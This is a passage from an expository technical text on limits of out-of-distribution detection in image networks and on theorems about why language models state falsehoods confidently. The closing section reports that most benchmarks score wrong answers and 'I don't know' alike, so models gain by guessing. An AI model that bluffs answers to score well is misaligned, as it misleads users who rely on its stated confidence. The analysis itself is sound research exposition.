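A bound on confidence can still be high, and lowering it also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues tested their method on a network trained to separate two similar classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method cut average confidence on greatly magnified noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, but it also cut confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. It added little computation. Predictions for the ten-class CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, while a version that treated every layer this way took 151 seconds.

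The proof covers only two classes. In experiments with more classes, the method usually worked, but a network for ten handwritten digits was still 99.9% confident on noise far from the training data when the method was applied only to its last layer. The method also made little difference for realistic images. A useful detector should usually rate a random unfamiliar image as less certain than a random familiar one. For CIFAR-10 photographs against pictures of house numbers, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

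Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee for any number of classes by adding two density models, which estimate how common an input is among the training images and among images in general. With $M$ classes, the corrected probability of class $y$ is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,\hat p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{M}\,\hat p(x \mid \text{out})}{\hat p(x \mid \text{in}) + \hat p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

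This formula is a weighted average of the network's output and an even split between the classes. For example, if a ten-class network reports a confidence of 0.99 for an image that is a hundred times as common under the "out" model as under the "in" model, the formula lowers the confidence to 0.11. The "out" model spreads more widely, so far from the data its density is much higher than the "in" model's, and the confidence must approach $1/M$. The guarantee also covers whole neighbourhoods of inputs, so the search around noise images found none with confidence above the limit.

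Meinke and Hein fitted the "out" model to 80 million small images. The error rate on familiar photographs rose from 5.6% to 5.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% for CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-100 network ordered only 80.2% of pairs correctly when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, compared with 78.6% for an ordinary network. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on the same extra images but has no guarantee, reached 81.6%. The proofs concern inputs that are numerically far from the data, but a photograph of a new kind of animal can be numerically close to familiar photographs.

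### How detectors score an input

A detector computes a number for each input and flags the input if the number is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest detectors use the network's confidence and flag low values. They need no extra training, but confidence ignores the overall size of the network scores from which it is computed.

Energy detectors take the size of the scores into account. They compute the logarithm of the sum $e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_n}$ and flag inputs for which it is low. Subtracting ten from each of the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 lowers this value from 2.42 to −7.58 but leaves the confidence unchanged. The method works if unfamiliar images tend to produce low scores in every class. It can fail badly where a ReLU network's scores grow with distance from the training data.

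Feature-distance detectors look inside the network, usually at the layer just before the scores. They record the values, or features, that each training image produces there and measure how far a new image's features are from them. One version uses the distance to the nearest training images. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the average of each class:

$$d(x, c) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

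Here $\phi(x)$ holds the features of the new image, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features normally vary within a class. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 for a feature with a standard deviation of 3.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can also signal an unfamiliar input. Ensembles need more computation than a single network, and the gain can be small. Meinke and Hein found that a five-network ensemble ordered 88.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 87.3% for a single network, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data.

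Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that methods for spotting ordinary mistakes on familiar images often fail on unfamiliar images and on deliberate attacks.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar image, in which the unfamiliar image gets the higher unfamiliarity score. Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar images score 0.5 and 0.9. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means the detector tends to give familiar images the higher scores.

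A working system needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on one, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95). They define it in two ways. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positives, set the threshold to catch 95% of them, and report the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so the false positives are unfamiliar images wrongly accepted. The two rates can differ for the same detector.

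Neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Imagine a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones and 999,900 normal ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (100) | 95 | 5 |
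| Normal (999,900) | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only one alarm in 527 is genuine. A camera that takes 30 images per second would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms every second, which rules out braking at each one. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to flag fewer than one normal image in 10,000 while still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones. (How a running system can combine or delay alarms is a separate design question.)

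### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best on every data set. ASH, a method that sets many of a network's inner values to zero, shows how much the ranking can change. In the table, "near" images are harder to detect than "far" ones, and all the unfamiliar images show new classes.

| AUROC | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
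|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |

For ImageNet, the researchers sorted the test sets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on them, which accounts for part of the gap between near and far results. Outlier exposure raised the near result on CIFAR-10 to 94.8%. The researchers did not test it on the full ImageNet because it is hard to find extra training images that don't overlap with the test images. Every method struggled with a stricter test, in which detectors had to accept familiar objects that were corrupted or drawn in another style while still rejecting new classes.

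Krumpl and colleagues extended the comparison to medical and industrial images, again with new classes as the unfamiliar ones. Their own detector, PRISM, joins features from several layers and combines two signals, the Mahalanobis distance along the main directions in which familiar images vary and the size of whatever lies outside those directions. They compared it with 22 others, some of which appear here:

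| AUROC | ImageNet | Endoscopy video | Wheat inspection | Average over all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.9% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 70.8% |
| Energy | 41.7% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 64.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.6% | 51.1% | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 89.8% | 73.7% | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 54.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 89.0% |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 93.9% |

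Confidence and energy did worse than guessing on the endoscopy and wheat images. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect on endoscopy but close to guessing on ImageNet. Setting the weight of each layer requires sample unfamiliar images, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the best weights changed with the samples. Tuning a detector on one kind of unfamiliar image may therefore make it worse at detecting another.

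Even a single detector's scores don't transfer well between studies. On ImageNet with the same network design, energy detection had AUROCs of 75.9% and 89.5% on two groups of images in the 2023 benchmark, but averaged 41.7% in a 2026 study. The later study added a third group, even less like the training data, but an AUROC of zero on that group alone wouldn't have lowered the average that far. Differently trained weights are a likely explanation.

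PRISM's lead is also less reassuring at a fixed threshold. Its FPR95 on ImageNet was 35.8%, so with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it would detect about 64 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example and miss 36, with the same 49,995 false alarms.

Larger models have not removed the difficulty with similar classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector separated handwritten digits perfectly but had an FPR95 of 37.3% on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the familiar data and a hand-picked set of new classes as the unfamiliar data, its FPR95 was 60.9%. These results are hard to compare with those of ordinary networks, because CLIP learned from a vast collection of images that may include the objects treated as unfamiliar.

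Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues examined the unfamiliar images that PRISM had accepted and found that many showed the new object as a small part of a typical ImageNet scene, or showed something that closely resembled a familiar class. If a photograph contains both a familiar object and a new one, "familiar" is a defensible answer, and a better detector would not necessarily score higher on it.

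## Whether any detector can recognise every unfamiliar input

Every detector in those benchmarks missed some unfamiliar images. Better designs may miss fewer, but it seems that none can catch them all, because training data cannot cover every kind of unfamiliar input. A useful detector has to accept some inputs, or the system it protects would never run. If a new source produces only inputs of the kind the detector accepts, the detector will miss all of them.

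The argument is valid, but it doesn't show whether such sources occur on real roads. Several proofs make its premises precise, and so show which ones an engineer could change.

### One score for every input

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that a detector can fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs even if its designers know the familiar distribution exactly. The detector they considered computes one score per input and flags the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. For any such score, there is a different source whose inputs the detector flags exactly as often as familiar ones, whatever the threshold, so its AUROC on that source is 50%, the same as guessing.

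Suppose only four images are possible:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| New source | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The detector uses the familiar probability as its score, so A and B score 0.1 while C and D score 0.4. If it flags everything below 0.2, it flags 20% of the images from either source. The proof generalises this example by moving probability among inputs that share a score. It assumes that enough inputs share scores, which is hard to avoid when a detector reduces millions of pixel values to one number.

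A different score could separate these two sources but would fail on another pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after specifying which unfamiliar inputs matter.

This example is unusual because the familiar source also produces every image that the new source produces, so the difference shows only in a collection of images. Ten images in a row without a B or a D would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the familiar source, so a system that could wait for ten images would probably detect the change. Waiting doesn't help with a fallen mattress that appears once. However, if the familiar source never produces images of mattresses, its density for those images is zero. A designer who knew that density exactly could flag every one, but real developers have to learn it from examples.

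### Learning from familiar examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when this is possible. In their set-up, all the training examples are familiar, but an unknown share $\alpha$ of later inputs is unfamiliar. The risk of a detector $h$ is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the average penalty for misclassifying or rejecting familiar inputs, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the average penalty for accepting unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable, for a given class of networks and a given set of possible situations, if some training algorithm satisfies

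$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\alpha(h_n) - \inf_h R_\alpha(h)\big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

in every one of those situations and for every $\alpha$ below 1. Here $h_n$ is the detector that the algorithm produces from $n$ examples, and the second term is the lowest risk within the class. The requirement is modest, since the algorithm only has to approach the best available detector as the data grow without limit.

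If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector can recognise every unfamiliar input without also rejecting some familiar ones. Suppose each input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 10 for familiar inputs and between 8 and 18 for unfamiliar ones. A fifth of each group then lies between 8 and 10. If a share $\alpha$ of later inputs is unfamiliar and every mistake counts as a loss of 1, accepting that range gives a risk of $0.2\alpha$, and rejecting it gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$. The better choice depends on whether $\alpha$ is above one half, which cannot be determined from familiar training examples, however many there are. If nine-tenths of later inputs are unfamiliar, a learner that accepts the range has a risk of 0.18, whereas rejecting it would give 0.02.

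Detection is not learnable with any class of networks that can both accept and reject inputs if the set of situations includes every possible pair of sources. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the work, includes the same result.

Learning can fail even without overlap. A network of fixed size can't draw every boundary, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs may alternate too finely for it to separate them. The best compromise then depends on $\alpha$ again. For fully connected networks, and for detectors that use confidence or energy, Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network can learn detection without overlap exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

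Digital images meet this condition, but only formally. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. One algorithm that satisfies the definition rejects every image it did not see in training. This works once the training data include nearly everything the familiar source can produce, but no developer will ever have that many photographs.

More useful guarantees need stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from every familiar one, and the inputs have a limited range, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible performance as the data grow. Another guarantee assumes that at least one of the networks considered makes no mistakes, and that an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is nowhere extremely dense or extremely sparse. The second condition excludes cases where the unfamiliar inputs are confined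 to a tiny set of images, the same kind of case that ruled out coverage guarantees for individual inputs. Under these assumptions, the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Fang and colleagues left the question open for new classes that closely resemble familiar ones.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition by also considering learning in which the required sample size can vary from case to case, rather than one size having to be enough in every situation. Several impossible cases become possible, and the paper provides algorithms for them, but some remain impossible even without overlap. In practice, under the relaxed definition, a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell when the data are sufficient.

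### High density without familiarity

A natural way to build a detector is to train a model of how probable each image is and flag the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a network that assigns a density to every image. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value that Glow would need to encode an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

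| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher probability density to images of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Across the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical gap was about 3,300 bits, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in density. Two other kinds of model behaved in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs than to new images of house numbers.

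Better training might seem to be the answer, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the true density doesn't settle which inputs are unusual. Density is probability per unit of input space, so it depends on the scale on which someone records the input. If a reversible function $f$ re-codes a single number $x$, the density changes to

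$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1 with density $2x$, so that dark scenes are rare. Squaring every value, or raising it to the fourth power, loses no information:

| Recorded value | Density of a dark scene ($x = 0.1$) | Density of a bright scene ($x = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low-density inputs would flag the dark scene on the first scale and the bright one on the last. On the middle scale, the two scenes have equal density, so it could not separate them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible re-coding of the inputs can produce almost any ranking of them by density. When each input consists of two or more values, a re-coding can even swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Camera makers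 choose sensor responses and processing for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection, but these choices also affect the density.

They also construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is dark grey, slightly lighter than the near-black pixels. Most people would pick out the white pixels as unusual. However, the white values fill a much smaller range than the black ones, so the two have the same true density, and a rule that flags low-density pixels picks out only the grey ones.

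Dividing one density by another removes the effect of scale, since re-coding the inputs changes both densities by the same factor. But the second density has to describe the unfamiliar inputs. Meinke and Hein's "out" model did this based on general images, so its usefulness depends on how well those images represent what the system will receive.

None of this proves that the choice of scale caused the result with the digits, and researchers disagree about what did. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood that a model $p$ gives to images from a source $q$:

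$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q)$$

The first term measures the mismatch between source and model, and the entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the source is. A source with little variety can therefore score well despite a poor match. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that the most probable outcomes need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur, and nearly all sequences that do occur contain about 75 heads. Images of house numbers might similarly be individually probable but collectively rare.

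Zhang and colleagues object that the set of typical sequences is an arbitrary standard, because replacing one of its members with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. They attribute the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images to errors in the models, and show that very small errors are enough. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 images of house numbers that should have a probability of zero. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the house numbers assigns each of them a probability of 1 in a million, and each familiar image 0.99 in a million. Its average log-likelihood on familiar images is only 0.01 below that of a perfect model. With just 100 images of house numbers, an error of 0.01% would be enough.

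Part of the failure appears correctable. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that models like Glow learn relations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. Changing the models' layers improved detection, although Zhang and colleagues note that it worsened the likelihoods. The improvement suggests a limit of particular designs. Whether a perfect model would succeed depends on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues admit is untestable, that the photographs' source could never produce a house number. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because even the slightest random noise in the pixels gives every image some density.

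### Doubt about the class and doubt about the source

Most of the detectors in the benchmarks reuse a network that developers trained to tell familiar classes apart, rather than modelling the density of images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake in principle. Low confidence indicates doubt about which familiar class is right, and a large feature distance indicates unusual values inside the network. Neither is the same as the input coming from a different source. For example, training a network only to distinguish cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane.

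In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues asked how well any detector could do with the features available from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector has. It still made errors on a set of new classes called ImageNet-OOD. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below 100%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because the experiment covers only linear rules applied to one layer. A detector that combines several layers, as PRISM does, may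 recover information that the last layer has lost.

Another experiment illustrates the trade-off in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by over ten points on average. But finding those directions required access to the unfamiliar images, and using the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and wildlife photographs as unfamiliar.

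Confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several labelled objects, so a network rightly has low confidence in any single label. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Confidence was also no lower on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, than on ordinary test images. Valdenegro-Toro found the same overlap in a dropout network trained on handwritten digits, which was very confident about some pictures of clothing and very uncertain about some digits.

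Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty as a signal of unfamiliar inputs. They reason that unlimited familiar data would remove a Bayesian network's uncertainty about its weights, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their test, a Bayesian last layer got worse at detection as the training set grew. Their argument depends on familiar data eventually fixing the network's behaviour everywhere, which is plausible for a single linear layer with few weights. Young's hidden bit is a counterexample for more flexible models, because no amount of data from region 0 reduces the uncertainty about region 1. The objection therefore applies more to common approximations than to epistemic uncertainty itself.

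They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires a density for the unfamiliar inputs as well as the familiar ones. They illustrate this with familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the correct familiar density has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that wrongly centres the familiar density far below 0 rates larger numbers as more unfamiliar and reaches 92.1%. If the unfamiliar inputs lay around −2 instead, the correct density would still score 85.5%, but the wrong one would drop to 7.9%. The recommended probability therefore cannot be estimated without some knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, so replacing today's scores with it would not by itself avoid the impossibility results.

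### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone may also alter a familiar image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting such images is not much easier than classifying them correctly.

Suppose a detector classifies an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance $\varepsilon$, either rejects it or still gives the right class. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects and is right for every alteration up to $\varepsilon/2$:

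1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts, return its class.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the class of the image that the search finds.

The search always succeeds, because the original lies within $\varepsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong class. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

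Searching all those images would take far too long for the reduction to provide a practical classifier, and the reduction doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. It is useful for checking reported results, because the classifier it constructs needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. For example, one detector's reported accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed alterations, not against ones chosen to fool the detector, and other researchers later defeated many of the 14. Results for methods with mathematical guarantees fit the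 theorem closely, with 39% accuracy for a classifier and 37% for a detector at twice the distance.

The proof works only for an unfamiliar input that is close to a familiar original. A new kind of object, such as a fallen mattress, has no such original, so the reduction does not apply to it.

### Changing the premises

No detector can recognise every unfamiliar input from familiar data alone, but engineers can also use other information. No proof here shows that a detector must miss a particular kind of unfamiliar object, such as a mattress.

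Restricting where and when a system operates reduces the sources of unfamiliar input it can meet and lets simpler instruments do some of the detection. A clock and a satellite receiver can detect that a car has left its permitted hours or roads without analysing images. But a mattress can still fall off a lorry on a permitted road, and Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred camera or a loosening sensor mount also shifts the data. Such restrictions are not an option for a car meant to drive anywhere.

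Adding a sensor can reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the example with numbers between 0 and 18, a second sensor with the same 20% overlap, varying independently of the first, would leave 4% of each source ambiguous. The largest possible regret from choosing the wrong rule would also fall to a fifth of its previous value. Much of this gain is lost when dirt or heavy rain affects both sensors, because their readings are then no longer independent. The second sensor makes a good boundary possible, but the learner still has no examples of unfamiliar inputs from which to work out where that boundary lies.

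Outlier exposure, which means training a network on examples of outliers, turns detection into ordinary classification for inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In their tests, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions. A car's network trained this way might detect more foreign signs but misread more stop signs at night.

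Developers can also state an assumption about unfamiliar inputs and derive the detector from it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this and shows that different assumptions lead to different ways of transforming a network's features. Stating the assumption lets a safety assessor challenge it, but the detector is only as reliable as the assumption.

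Some detectors keep adapting during use, which gives them access to data that no developer collected, but they risk training on their own errors. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses this feedback and derives a limit on false alarms that holds as conditions drift and needs no labelled data. It also derives a matching impossibility bound. False alarms are easier to limit than misses because they concern familiar inputs, and developers have samples of those. With held-back familiar images, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction can cap the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags, provided the source of the images stays the same. A cap on missed unfamiliar objects, such as mattresses, would need a sample of them or an assumption that stands in for one.

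## Whether language models must state falsehoods with confidence

A language model may invent an answer when someone asks about a fact that its training text did not contain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

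A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It writes by drawing from these probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities of a statement's pieces gives the probability of the whole statement. Developers first train the model to predict a huge collection of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it to be more useful and truthful in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

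Several theorems seem to show that hallucinations are unavoidable. They rest on different assumptions, the most important of which concerns what the model is trained to imitate.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies an idealised case. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the source of the documents never changes, and the model writes statements without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, so the training data give no reason to believe one unseen statement over another. Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.

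The share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often the source will produce a fact that the training data lack. If one training statement is removed at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly that share. The next statement from the source relates to the training data in almost the same way as the removed statement relates to the rest, so its chance of containing a new fact is about the same.

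A calibrated model has to write unseen statements at least about as often as the source does. Since it can't tell which of them are true, nearly all of the ones it writes are false. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - C - 300\,\frac{F}{A} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $M$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, $C$ is the model's miscalibration, $F$ and $A$ are the numbers of true and of plausible false statements, and $n$ is the number of training statements.

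Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements about lunches, and 20 million of them report a fact that appears nowhere else, so $M$ is 0.20. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0007. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates in at least 19.9% of its statements. This minimum falls to 4.9% with a miscalibration of 0.15, and to zero with 0.20 or more.

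Kalai and Vempala's theorem uses an unusual definition of calibration, which compares how often the model writes a statement with how often that statement occurs in the source. Statements that the model writes with a probability of one in a million must also have an average frequency of one in a million in the source. For image classifiers, calibration compares confidence in an answer with the share of answers that are correct. A model with no information about someone's birthday can meet the classifier standard by giving each date a confidence of 1/365 and declining to name one. To meet Kalai and Vempala's standard, it has to name dates as often as its source does, which means making them up. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must state falsehoods.

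The bound also doesn't cover every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about references to published articles, which usually appear several times in the training data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. They also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. A simple program that repeats known facts 80% of the time and invents statements the other 20% is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its output is false.

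### From writing statements to judging them

The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares writing valid text with an apparently easier task, which is to judge whether a given response is valid. In the test for this second task, half the responses are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training source, and half are drawn evenly from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge:

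1. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors.
2. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the errors. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together the model writes them with a probability of at least $a$.
3. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a share $b$ of the valid responses. If the model is calibrated, it writes rejected responses with a total probability of $b$. The valid ones among them account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, where $|V|$ is the number of valid responses, so the rest must be errors.
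4. The model's error rate is therefore at least $a + b$ minus $|V|/|E|$, while the judge's error rate is $(a+b)/2$.

With an allowance $\delta$ for miscalibration, this gives

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The bound can be tight, as it is for a birthday that never appeared in training. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. This makes $a$ equal to 0 and $b$ equal to 1. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and a random guess is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

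For a collection of birthdays, the minimum again depends on the share of facts that appear once. If 20% of 100 million training examples are facts that appear once, Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives a calibrated model a minimum error rate of about 18%. The earlier formula gives no useful minimum for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the term $300F/A$ about 0.82.

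This version requires a weaker form of calibration, in which responses above the threshold need only have the same total probability in the model as in the source. Pretraining pushes models towards this. If those responses make up 70% of the source but only 60% of the model's output, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so the loss is not yet at its minimum.

Some errors come from an inadequate model rather than missing facts. A model that predicts each word from the previous two uses only "out of" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. It must be wrong at least half the time, but a model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while a related model that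 spells out the word before answering correctly counts one. These failures are inherent to particular types of model, so developers can avoid them by switching to another type.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had pretraining alone. Their counterexample is a system that looks up answers in a fixed table, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know", which would never hallucinate. This system breaks the calibration condition because it declines to answer far more often than its source does, but a user who wants correct answers has no reason to object to that.

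Being able to write "I don't know" doesn't by itself stop a model from stating falsehoods with confidence. A pretrained model produces the phrase about as often as it appears in the training text, and people rarely write about facts they don't know, such as a stranger's birthday. Post-training has to teach the model to decline to answer more often than people do in that text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's other assumptions, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucinations. The model also has to stop writing anything absent from its training data. Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones. Each unseen statement then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and with probability at least 99%, at least 99.99% of what the model writes beyond its training data is false.

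That figure follows almost directly from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums or logical consequences, where a model can write true sentences that nobody has written before. Das and Srivastava note that feedback about which statements are false may also reduce hallucinations without stopping the model from writing new statements.

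So a model can avoid these bounds by declining every question that concerns an arbitrary fact it has not learned. It then answers fewer questions, and it must still distinguish the questions that depend on such facts from those it can work out. Saying "I don't know" can also do harm, because when an operator asks whether a valve should open, someone still has to decide.

### When guessing pays

The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns development choices rather than statistics. They blame the persistence of hallucinations after post-training on the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial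 credit.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, an answer with a probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$.

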